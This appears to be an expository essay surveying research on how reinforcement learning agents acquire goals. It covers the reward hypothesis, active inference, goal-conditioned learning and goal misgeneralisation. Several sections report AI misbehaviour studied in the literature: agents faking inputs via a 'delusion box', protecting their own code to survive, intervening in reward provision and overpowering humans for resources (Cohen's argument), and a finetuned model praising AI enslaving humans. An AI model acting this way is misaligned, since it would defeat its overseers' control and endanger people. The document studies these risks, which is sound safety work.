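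The reward ignores what the robot did in the previous room. If the state includes the last tool used, a reward of 1 for each change of tool solves this problem. The same problem arises when a robot must go all the way around a grid in either direction, because whether a clockwise step is right depends on which way the robot was already going.

Such cases aren't rare. Abel and colleagues tested random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. They also found an efficient procedure that constructs a matching reward or determines that none exists.

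Adding memory can also make some goals that involve risk achievable. Suppose a coin toss gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If it always chooses 1, its total averages 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. If it chooses the opposite of the first reward, its total is always 1, with no variance. An owner who subtracts more than twice the variance from the average prefers the second policy, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

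Goals with limits are harder to express as reward maximisation. Suppose the owner wants as many cans binned as possible, with an average of no more than one complaint a day. Each day, Plan A bins one can and causes no complaints, while Plan B bins three cans and causes two complaints, so the owner prefers A. Now suppose that the robot stays in its dock on half of all days, chosen at random. Plan B then averages 1.5 cans and one complaint a day, which is within the limit, while Plan A averages 0.5 cans. The owner now prefers B, and this reversal violates independence.

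Researchers agree on the mathematics here but disagree about what it implies for the hypothesis. In *The Reward Hypothesis is False*, Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward can express certain multi-objective or risk-averse tasks, and conclude that the hypothesis is wrong. *Scalar reward is not enough*, a published response to Silver and colleagues, makes a similar objection. Bowling and colleagues say that goals with constraints don't always fit their notion of "goals and purposes". This makes the hypothesis easier to defend, but only by excluding goals that engineers have.

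In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues also question completeness, the requirement that any two experiences can be compared. A person may have no common measure for a walk on the beach and breakfast, or for happiness and justice. They advise designers to be aware of what they give up when they express a goal as a reward.

### Rewards that mix means with ends

Even when a suitable reward exists, people may write down the wrong one. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study reward functions that reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. Designers often add rewards for these steps to speed up learning. Such rewards can also be included unintentionally when a program infers the reward function from people's choices. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, a program may infer that she likes the taste.

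Marklund and colleagues show how much damage a mistaken reward can do with an example of three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, collects a large reward and returns to waiting. If the large reward is 20 and the wait averages 98 steps, a full cycle takes 100 steps on average and earns 19, or 0.19 per step. If the designer mistakenly sets the intermediate state's reward to +1, the cycle appears to earn 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1 per step. An agent that maximises the mistaken reward will therefore stay there forever and receive a true reward of −1 per step, the worst result possible.

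This is the opposite of what happened with the worm-hunting bird, which did far better with a reward that differed from its designers' criterion. Marklund and colleagues prove the result only for their example, but they expect similar problems wherever the agent can rarely revisit the final goal and can easily linger at a step towards it. Their second paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), argues that pursuing any fixed objective of this kind tends to end in catastrophe once the agent is capable enough. Both papers assume an agent that optimises the reward it is given, so neither tests whether training produces such an agent.

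### AIXI and the delusion box

If an agent maximises a signal it receives, controlling the signal could be easier than doing the task. The standard model for thinking about this is AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter that no real computer could run. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses AIXI as its model of an agent that stands apart from its environment. At each step, AIXI sends out an action and gets back an observation and a reward. It considers every program that could have produced its history so far, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

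Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the rule for this kind of agent in two lines:

v(ha) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · v(hao)

v(h) = w · u(h) + maxₐ v(ha)

Here h is the history so far, a is an action and o is the observation that follows. The first line averages over possible observations, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is (ρ). The second adds the utility of the present moment, u(h), to the value of the best next action. The weight w sets how far ahead the agent looks. In AIXI, u(h) is the latest reward.

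By definition, AIXI's goal is to maximise reward. Experience changes its beliefs about the world but not u, which defines its goal, so it doesn't learn that goal. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised this in 2022 as an objection to treating AIXI as a guide to trained networks.

Ring and Orseau then give the agent a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite its inputs before they reach it, and which the agent can set to produce the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the probability the agent assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it would earn without using the box. Using the box earns at least P, while not using it earns at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), even if the agent would get full reward in a world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), if not sooner. That threshold is 67% for an agent that earns 0.5 without the box, and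 91% for one that earns 0.9.

Other goals besides reward have this problem. Ring and Orseau consider an agent with a fixed goal defined by its observations, and it fakes the observations if this is quicker than achieving the goal. An agent whose goal is to predict its inputs makes them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has no reason to fake its inputs, because it would learn nothing from them. Any goal that the agent checks solely through its inputs seems to be at risk.

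They also let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program always does the same useless thing, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is survival. It can get full reward from the box for as long as it exists, so it only needs to protect its own code.

These conclusions follow from how Ring and Orseau define the agents, as long as the agent has learned about the box. Whether a trained network resembles any of these agents is a separate empirical question.

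### Judging plans by the current reward function

One response is to change what the agent maximises. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter propose current-RF optimisation, in which the agent judges every plan by its current reward function. If the trash robot could reprogram its training computer to give a reward of 100 at every step, a robot that predicts the reward it will receive would rate this plan highly. A robot using its current function would instead count cans in the bin, find that the plan adds none and reject it. It still maximises a reward function, but it has no reason to change that function to get higher rewards.

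The robot might still tamper with the function's inputs. If the function uses camera images, the robot could hold a picture of a full bin in front of the camera. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* suggests defining utility on the agent's model of the world, so that its utility depends on the bin rather than the picture. This requires an accurate model, but an agent with a bad model will have simpler problems, such as mistaking a dangerous object for a harmless one.

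Michael Cohen's *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022) argues that Everitt and colleagues' solution to input tampering works only if the agent already knows its environment, and that no designer can write a perfect model of the real world by hand. Cohen also regards tampering with the reward function as a false problem for a planning agent that already knows the function, because such an agent has no reason to model it as something its actions could change.

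### The argument of Cohen, Hutter and Osborne

In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022), the agent treats reward as information from which it must work out its goal. The trash robot, for example, could conclude that its goal is to bin cans or to get a 1 into the computer's memory, since everything it has seen in training fits both. If it presses the button without a can and a 1 appears, the first hypothesis fails, but no observation of reward could refute the second. If it then plans for the long term, it has a reason to protect the memory from anyone who might interfere.

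In the essay, Cohen defends the six assumptions behind this argument:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a human does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on them.
3. It has no large bias against the idea that its goal is the physical reward signal.
4. It can test that idea against the intended goal at little cost.
5. If nobody can find a theoretical reason why something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
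6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win, including a contest with humans for control of resources.

Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced agent planning for the long term would kill everyone, and puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI above 35%.

It follows from logic that an agent cannot use reward alone to tell the message from its meaning. The six assumptions, however, are claims about real systems, and Cohen accepts that some could fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards would probably believe that reward comes from winning, because that theory is much simpler than one involving a computer and a memory cell. Cohen expects this bias to disappear in agents that work in the real world. An agent that cares only about the near future might also decide that the experiment isn't worthwhile, because it would take up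 much of the time the agent cares about.

The argument also relies on an assumption missing from the list, that the agent chooses its actions by predicting reward. AIXI does this by definition, but a trained policy network may not. Cohen discusses this objection when discussing the first assumption, and replies with an example in which an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must notice what earns reward, guess why and then pursue it. Cohen argues that an agent with this ability would also try it in other settings and find that it works there too.

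This is a good argument that some tasks require an agent to reason about reward. It applies best to agents that can see their reward while they act, and a robot trained with policy gradients may never receive reward as an input. Even a player that can see the score may use it only to find out what the game is about. Cohen treats looking for the cause of success and looking for the cause of reward as the same thing when reward measures success. But the two differ once the player can edit the score, because only a player that cares about the score itself will then stop playing. It is an empirical question which kind of player training produces, and researchers began testing language models for reward tampering in 2024.

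## Agents that reach target states without reward, from 2009

Cohen's argument concerns agents that receive a reward and have to work out where it comes from. Other researchers have built agents that receive no reward from outside, only an example or an expectation of the state they should reach. If these agents reach that state despite disturbances, goals can arise without reward training. It is harder to settle whether the agents also manage without value estimates.

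### Acting to make a prediction come true

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, questioned whether an agent needs reward to learn good behaviour. Their alternative, active inference, treats action as a way of making predictions come true. The agent has a model that predicts its sensory signals, and it keeps a quantity called free energy as low as it can:

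F = −ln p(s) + D

Here p(s) is the probability the model assigns to the signals s, and −ln p(s) is the surprise, which is 0.7 when that probability is 0.5 and 4.6 when it is 0.01. D measures how far the agent's beliefs about the causes of the signals are from the best beliefs its model allows. Since D is never negative, an agent that keeps F low also keeps its surprise low.

The agent can lower F by changing its beliefs to fit the signals, or by acting so that the signals change to fit its beliefs. Suppose a robot expects to be at the top of a hill, at position 1, but senses that it is at the bottom, at position 0. If it trusts its expectation four times as much as its senses, its best compromise is to believe it is at 0.8. This leaves a large gap between belief and sensation, which it can close by climbing. If it trusts its expectation only a quarter as much as its senses, it will believe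 it is at 0.2 and have much less reason to move.

Friston and colleagues report that people who hear this idea invariably object that the agent should sit in a dark room, where nothing surprising happens. They reply that this works only for a while. The agent will eventually become dehydrated or run low on blood sugar, states that its model treats as very unlikely. A living agent's expectations must therefore include the conditions it needs to stay alive.

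They tested the idea on the mountain-car problem, a standard exercise in reinforcement learning. A car in a valley has to park on a hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. It must first back up the opposite slope and then use the momentum from rolling down, so a program that only moves the car closer to the parking place will fail.

For training, Friston and colleagues built a version of the valley with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place and held it there. They switched off the agent's ability to act and let it sense the car's motion over 16 trials, each with random pushes. The agent learned to expect that a car in this valley ends up parked on the hill. They then removed the extra forces, switched action on and stopped further learning. The car no longer moved as the agent predicted, so the agent used the engine to cancel the difference. The car backed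 away from the parking place, gathered speed and climbed the hill, where the agent kept the engine pushing gently to stop it sliding back. A simulated wind hardly changed the car's path. When Friston and colleagues lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations, the car at first rocked back and forth more than it needed to. With lower confidence still, the agent wavered at the bottom of the valley, and finally it stopped resisting gravity.

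Holding a course against an unexpected wind is part of having a goal in the behavioural sense. But Friston and colleagues made the problem easier by giving the agent the correct form of the equations of motion, so it only had to learn the numbers in them. They also used an optimisation procedure to choose training forces that brought the car's final position close to a desired one. The researchers still had to specify the target and find a way to it, but they did this by arranging what the agent experienced rather than by scoring its actions. In that respect, the agent is more like the robot that learned from recordings of people tidying up than the one that learned from button presses.

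### Reward under another name

If an agent "expects" to be on top of the hill, never gives up this expectation and always acts to fulfil it, it seems to want to be on top of the hill. Samuel Gershman and Nathaniel Daw, among others, have questioned whether probability can replace utility in this way. A commenter on *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand Friston On Free Energy*, a blog post about the theory, says that prior expectations and utility functions are isomorphic, meaning that each can be translated into the other.

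Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, worked out such a translation. They turn a reward function R into a preferred distribution C, which gives the share of the time the agent expects to spend in each state:

C(s) = exp(βR(s)) / Σ exp(βR(s′))

The sum covers all states s′, and β sets how strongly the agent favours rewarding ones. Suppose a can in the bin has a reward of 1 and a can on the floor has 0. With β at 1, the agent expects the can to be in the bin 73% of the time, and with β at 5, 99.3% of the time. Taking the logarithms of the expectations gives back the rewards, apart from a constant and a choice of scale.

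An active inference agent can still behave differently from a reward maximiser. When it can observe states directly, it picks the plan with the smallest mismatch between predicted outcomes and C. With β at 1, a plan that always bins the can has a mismatch of 0.31, while a sloppy plan that succeeds 73% of the time has a mismatch of 0. The agent therefore chooses the sloppy plan, though the reliable one earns more reward. With β at 5, the mismatches are 0.007 for the reliable plan and 0.77 for the sloppy one, so the agent chooses the reliable plan, as a reward maximiser would. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as β grows without limit, the sequence of actions with the smallest mismatch also has the highest expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent picks the one that leaves the most options open.

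Even in that limit, the standard version of active inference guarantees the best choice only when the agent plans a single step ahead, because it evaluates fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the trash robot can throw a can down a chute that works 70% of the time, or enter a corridor with two doors to the bin, one of which is open at random. Any fixed plan through the corridor, such as "enter, then go left", works half the time, so the standard agent uses the chute. A robot that plans to look first and then take the open door always succeeds. Da Costa and colleagues show that a newer, recursive version of active inference plans this way and maximises reward over any finite number of steps. Their proofs assume the agent already knows the reward function and how its actions change the world.

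One reply to the objection is that people don't only maximise reward. They also explore and keep their options open, and active inference builds in both tendencies. But Da Costa and colleagues accept that exploring usually brings more reward in the long run, so this behaviour isn't evidence for one theory over the other. Friston and colleagues also acknowledge that their training environment contained an implicit cost function. A later mountain-car agent, in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, is given an explicit cost function, although it does no value learning.

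The objection is right that a reward function can express the mountain-car agent's target. Work on the reward hypothesis showed that the same is true of a great many goals, but this doesn't show that reward produced them. During training, the mountain-car agent couldn't act and received no score. It learned from errors in its predictions.

### Reward derived from a set point

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, keep reward but derive it from a target state. They consider theories of conditioning circular because these theories hold that animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. To avoid this, they define reward by the body's needs.

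Each regulated quantity, such as temperature or blood sugar, has a current level hᵢ and a set point hᵢ*. The drive D measures how far the body as a whole, H, is from its set points:

D(H) = (Σᵢ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The reward for an outcome that changes the body by K is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

The numbers n and m determine how sharply the drive rises with distance from the set point. When n is 4 and m is 2, a meal worth four units of energy brings the following rewards.

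| Energy deficit | Water deficit | Drive before the meal | Drive after the meal | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 36 | 64 |
| 5 | 0 | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 9 | −8 |
| 10 | 10 | 141 | 106 | 35 |

The same meal has the most value for a very hungry animal, less for one that is also very thirsty, and negative value for one that is nearly full. This definition of reward therefore fits the experiment in which rats approached a lever associated with salt once they lacked sodium. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the definition to dopamine responses to sodium.

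Keramati and Gutkin prove that the behaviour that maximises discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of drives. The proof depends on discounting. Suppose an animal has a drive of 4. It can go straight to 0 for a reward of 4, or let its drive rise to 9 first, for rewards of −5 and then 9. Without discounting, both routes are worth 4, because recovering from a setback gives the animal back the reward it lost. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct route is still worth 4, but the indirect route is worth only 3.1.

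The theory also explains why animals act before a need arises. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin describe, animals received a cue and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learns the same response, because warming up in advance leads to a smaller total deviation from normal temperature.

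An animal can't wait for its food to digest before it learns, so in their model it estimates the effect of food or water from taste and other sensations in the mouth. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water. When pecking a new key brought water into the mouth, the animals pecked it until they were no longer thirsty. When it brought the same amount of water directly into the stomach, they never got into the habit of pecking it, although the water met the same need. Saccharin, by contrast, tastes valuable but provides no energy.

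In this theory, reward is a means of reaching a bodily target, but the learning system works only with the reward. An animal can therefore learn to seek saccharin because it estimates that saccharin will reduce a need, even though it doesn't. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that their drive is the same as surprise in the free energy theory, provided that an animal's probability of being in a bodily state is proportional to exp(−D). They also point out that the free energy theory doesn't need reward, whereas their agent can keep its body stable only by computing reward. Their work supports the idea that evolution can specify a target without specifying a reward for each object, but it doesn't show that an animal can learn to reach the target without reward.

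### Choosing the goal after the attempt

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains a single policy to reach many targets. The policy receives a goal along with the current state, so the same network controls a robot whether it is told to carry a can to the bin or to the window. At first the robot fails nearly every time, and if it receives a reward only for success, it has almost nothing to learn from.

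In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced hindsight experience replay, which lets an agent learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot sets out for a bin and ends up at a window. The method stores the episode as a failure to reach the bin, then stores a second copy with the window as the goal. The robot succeeded in that copy, so the training program gives it the reward for success. Nobody has to judge whether ending up at the window was good. The method still uses reward, but the reward depends only on whether the robot reached the specified goal state.

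Relabelling can also work without reward. Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning treats a later state in a recorded episode as the goal and trains the policy to copy the actions that led there. The robot that ended up at the window would learn to go to the window when told to.

Contrastive reinforcement learning learns which actions tend to lead to which future states. In the procedure described in *A Single Goal is All You Need* (Liu, Tang and Eysenbach, 2024), the program takes a state and an action from its records, along with a state that occurred a random number of steps later. It learns to distinguish that later state from states drawn from elsewhere in the records. One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers, φ(s, a), and another turns a possible future state into a list of the same length, ψ(s′). The score for the pair is the inner product φ(s, a)ᵀψ(s′).

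Suppose the real future state scores 2 and each of three decoys scores 0. The program then gives the real state a probability of e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. Training raises the real state's score relative to the decoys' scores. If it reached 4 while the decoys stayed at 0, the probability would be 95%. Meanwhile, the program trains the policy to choose actions that score highly for the goal it has been given, and the environment doesn't provide a reward at any point.

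In earlier versions of the method, the agent practised on many goals, from easy to hard. Liu and colleagues gave the agent one hard goal to pursue in every practice episode. They expected this to work badly, because the agent's scores for the goal should be meaningless until it has reached the goal, and the method includes no explicit step to make it explore.

The contrastive agent attempted four simulated tasks. In three, a robot arm had to put a lid on a box, move a block into a bin or insert a peg into a hole. In the fourth, a moving point had to get through a spiral maze. An agent acting at random never succeeded in 600,000 episodes of each arm task or 400,000 episodes of the maze. The contrastive agent first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid, 9,329 with the block, 15,895 with the peg and 11,724 in the maze. All five training runs eventually solved the arm tasks.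 Long before its first success with the block, the agent had learned to move its hand, then push the block, then pick it up. Soft actor-critic, a standard reward-trained method, rarely reached the goal, even with hindsight experience replay or a detailed reward for partial progress.

The trained agents also did well on the behavioural test for goals. Liu and colleagues moved the lid or the peg by up to five centimetres in each direction. The success rate stayed high when they did this at the start of an episode and fell somewhat when they did it partway through. An agent that dropped the peg bent down and picked it up. In the block task, an agent from one run pushed the block against the wall and flicked it into the bin, while one from another run lifted the block and gently let it fall. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent a goal in a maze that it could not reach, it seemed to head for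 the goal anyway and got stuck.

Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, applied contrastive learning to harder tasks, using neural networks with up to 1,024 layers. Networks for reinforcement learning usually have two to five. They measured how many of the 1,000 time steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal, so an agent that always arrived but took a long time would still score low. These are some of their results for simulated humanoids, four-legged "ants" and robot arms.

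| Task | Steps near the goal, 4 layers | Steps near the goal, 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, open ground | 12.6 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3.2 | 159 |
| Ant, big maze | 61 | 441 |
| Arm, picking from a bin | 38 | 219 |
| Arm, pushing an object (easy version) | 308 | 762 |

Performance often jumped at a particular depth. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In the U-shaped maze, a humanoid with 256 layers learned to vault over the wall. Wang and colleagues also trained ants on journeys of up to 3 units and tested them on journeys of up to 6 units around a wall. The 4-layer ants managed only the easiest of these, while the 64-layer ants sometimes completed the hardest. The methods that learn from reward stopped improving at about 4 layers.

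Both papers show that an agent can learn to pursue a target state robustly and flexibly without a reward from its environment. The designers still supply the target as an input to the policy, so neither paper shows how an agent might acquire a target of its own.

### Whether reachability is a value estimate

Liu and colleagues state that the learned score encodes a value estimate. When training succeeds,

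φ(s, a)ᵀψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

Here ρ(g) is how often the goal state g appears as a future state in the agent's records, and Q is the discounted probability of being at the goal after taking action a in state s. Suppose a robot will reach the goal in 15 steps and then stay there. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q is 0.99¹⁵, or 0.86, the same as the trash robot's return for a single reward of 1 after 15 steps. Since ρ(g) is the same for every action, the score and Q rank actions in the same order. The "reward" in Q is the probability of arriving at the goal on the next step, and the agent never has to observe it.

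This equation doesn't explain how the agent first finds the goal, since its early estimates of Q are meaningless. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues propose an answer in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025). They assume that training makes φ(s, a) equal to the average of ψ over the future states that follow. The policy's objective is then the same as collecting an internal reward for each state's similarity to the goal, ψ(s)ᵀψ(g). At first the network represents nearly all states alike, so they all seem similar to the goal. As the agent visits places without finding the goal, training makes their representations less similar to the goal's, and the agent moves on to places that still seem similar. Once it has found the goal, the representations of states along the successful path become more similar to the goal's, and the agent starts to follow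 that path reliably. They found the same pattern in a simple version that stores its representations in a table, so the pattern doesn't depend on neural networks.

The contrastive agent therefore needs no external reward, though it still relies on estimates of value. If someone cuts the wire to the button, the value-based trash robot's value for binning falls with every unrewarded drop. A contrastive robot given the goal of getting the can into the bin doesn't depend on such a wire, so its estimates will fall only if its actions stop leading to cans in the bin. An engineer can also send it to the window by changing the goal, without waiting for it to learn a new set of rewards.

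Goal-conditioned behavioural cloning is a better candidate for pursuing goals without learning value, because it copies actions without estimating how good they are. Wang and colleagues found that it made no meaningful progress on the humanoid tasks or in the ants' big maze, but had some success with the robot arms, where a deeper network helped with the easy pushing task. So far, agents can learn to reach some goals without learning value, but methods that learn value have done much better on hard tasks when the agent has to gather its own experience.

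### Dispositions learned by imitation

Large language models first learn by imitation, predicting the next piece of text in an enormous number of documents that people wrote. Developers can then use supervised finetuning to train the model to reproduce example answers. Neither stage uses reward, and finetuning on a narrow set of examples can change the model's behaviour broadly.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They finetuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a programming request with code that has security flaws, without telling the user. When asked about unrelated topics, the finetuned model gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI enslaving humans. On a selected set of open-ended questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and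 colleagues also trained a model on examples in which the user asks for insecure code for a computer security class. That model didn't become misaligned, so the insecure code alone was not responsible. The first model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly supply such code.

GPT-4o learned to write insecure code by imitation, without any reward for malicious answers, yet it became hostile on other topics too. Imitation can thus produce a general disposition, and by 2026 researchers were using it deliberately to train models to please one particular authority. But GPT-4o had already been trained with human feedback before Betley and colleagues started, so their result doesn't show what imitation would do by itself. Giving hostile answers to many questions is also not pursuing a target state, which would require the model to do what is needed to bring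 about some outcome.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked seven language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, or adopting one policy or another. They fitted a ranking to each model's choices, and these rankings predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94%. They then had the models write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese as competition entries, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. They compared entries written for outcomes high in a model's ranking with entries written for outcomes low in it. A panel of other language models judged the entries without knowing the promised outcomes.

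Entries the models wrote for outcomes they preferred won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. This is evidence against the models caring about the outcomes they had chosen, because caring should have led them to write better entries. The models could write better, and the judges could tell when they did. When Zhou and Ackerman added an instruction stressing the importance of doing well, the resulting entries won 76.8% of comparisons with entries written without it. Calling the model "world-class" at the task instead of "skilled" produced a win rate of 61.2%.

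A consistent set of choices is therefore weak evidence that a model has goals in the behavioural sense. The test could miss a real preference, because a model may not believe that a fictional sponsor will pay for the outcome it prefers, or may not tend to write better when more is at stake. The models did respond to the stakes in one case, when winning would fund something harmful. Their entries then won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries written for no cause. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to reject, so the drop may reflect that training rather than the models' own rankings.

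## Trained agents that pursued something other than reward, 2019 to 2023

An agent trained with reward can end up pursuing a goal other than reward. In 2019, researchers worked out how this might happen, and by 2021 they had examples from simple video games.

### Optimised for reward without optimising it

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, if anything. In one of their examples, a designer searches through possible bottle caps for one that will hold water in, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything.

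Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Training counts as an optimiser because it searches through settings of a network's weights. The trained network may only follow useful rules of thumb, or it may carry out a search of its own. If it does search, they call it a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. The base objective is the objective of the training process, which in reinforcement learning is generally the expected return.

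Programmers choose the base objective but can't directly set the mesa-objective. If an agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in its training mazes is red, training doesn't favour an agent that heads for doors over one that heads for red things. The two will behave differently only in a maze with blue doors and other red objects.

Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, uses the same maze in the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) to argue that an agent's goal depends only on its policy. Mikulik concludes that the reward function can't be the policy's objective because the policy picks each action without using the reward signal, and "one cannot be pursuing something one has no direct access to".

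That last step seems too strong. People pursue a good reputation without direct access to others' opinions of them. Similarly, a policy could contain a concept of reward and choose actions it expects to bring reward, even if it never receives the reward signal as input. The trash robot could learn about the button by watching the person press it. But Mikulik is right that training on reward doesn't automatically give the policy reward, or anything else, as a goal.

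### Why training might favour a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues expected networks to develop internal search mainly when their tasks are varied. They illustrate this with a simple model, in which the total optimisation that goes into each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

Here P is the amount of optimisation that training can do, and N is the number of situations that each need a different policy. The network itself does an amount x of optimisation each time it acts, and training uses f(x) of P to build a network that can do this. Suppose P is 1,000 and each unit of x uses 10 units of P. With two situations, a network that does no search gets 500 units of optimisation for each, while a network that relies entirely on search gets 100. With a hundred situations, the first gets only 10 units for each and the second still gets 100. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the model makes many questionable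 assumptions.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives reasons to expect a trained model's own objective, the mesa-objective, to be a proxy, meaning something that correlated with the base objective during training. A proxy can save the model a lot of computation, as a dislike of pain saves people from working out how each injury would affect their number of descendants. Proxies can also be simpler to represent. A cleaning robot whose objective is to have as much dust as possible in its vacuum cleaner will clean floors well until it finds a potted plant and tips out the soil to vacuum it up.

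Even when the training data contain enough information to identify the right objective, training may not use it. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and that reward depends on the lamp. The delay before the reward shows that it depends on the lamp rather than the button. But training selects agents by their behaviour, and an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light.

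Hubinger and colleagues deliberately gave no demonstrations of mesa-optimisation, because they thought it would occur mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

### The coin at the end of the level

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) were the first to demonstrate that a trained agent could keep its skills in new conditions and use them for the wrong goal. They later retitled the paper *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and goal misgeneralisation is now the usual name for the effect. They didn't look for internal search, and they say that their results don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation. They attribute a goal to an agent if doing so helps predict its behaviour.

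Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to a coin on the far right, the only source of reward. Koch and colleagues used a policy gradient method with a critic to train an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, too many for it to succeed by memorising moves.

Then they put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the hazards, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. It sometimes ran into the coin, apparently by accident. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and also made the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost exactly as much reward as when it could see the coin. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent outperformed a baseline by only 3.63%,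 which could be due to its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. The more often the coin moved in training, the less often the agents ran past it in the test. Moving it 2% of the time cut these failures to roughly a third. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of each training level, and their agent learned to find it anywhere.

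The coin was the only source of reward in all these experiments, but whether the agent learned to pursue it depended on what else in the level coincided with reward. In the 2023 *CoinRun* study, an agent called ACE continued learning in levels where the coin had moved, and it learned to go for the coin even though it received no reward information in those levels.

### What the CoinRun agent was heading for

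Koch and colleagues found evidence that the agent was not pursuing the end of the level as a target state. They made the wall at the end permeable. An agent that wanted to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right.

Koch and colleagues found that the critic had learned something different when they compared its value estimates for 950 images from various stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. The estimates were much higher near the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, but the agent walked away from that position.

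The result bears on the question of value estimates because the finished policy didn't pursue what the critic valued, even though the critic had helped to train it. But it also weakens CoinRun as an example of a goal in the behavioural sense, since the agent may have learned only to travel in one direction, without aiming for any destination. It had still learned far more than a fixed series of movements, because it could get around many kinds of obstacle.

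### Cheese, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues' other experiments give better evidence that an agent was heading for a particular place. In one, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. To get there, it had to find its way through unfamiliar mazes, which often required moving away from the corner.

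In a second maze experiment, the reward was a yellow gem in a random place, so no position or direction could serve as a proxy. Given a choice between a yellow star and a red gem at test time, the agent almost always went to the star. "Go to yellow things" and "go to gems" fit the training equally well, so neither choice is clearly a mistake, and the agent's preference must have come from the network and the learning algorithm. This kind of test also needs a measure of skill. The follow-up *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used small mazes without dead ends, where even an agent that moved at random usually reached one of the objects in time.

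The third environment contained keys and chests. Opening a chest used up one key and brought a reward, while picking up a key brought none. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the agent needed every key to get the most reward. The test reversed this ratio, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying.

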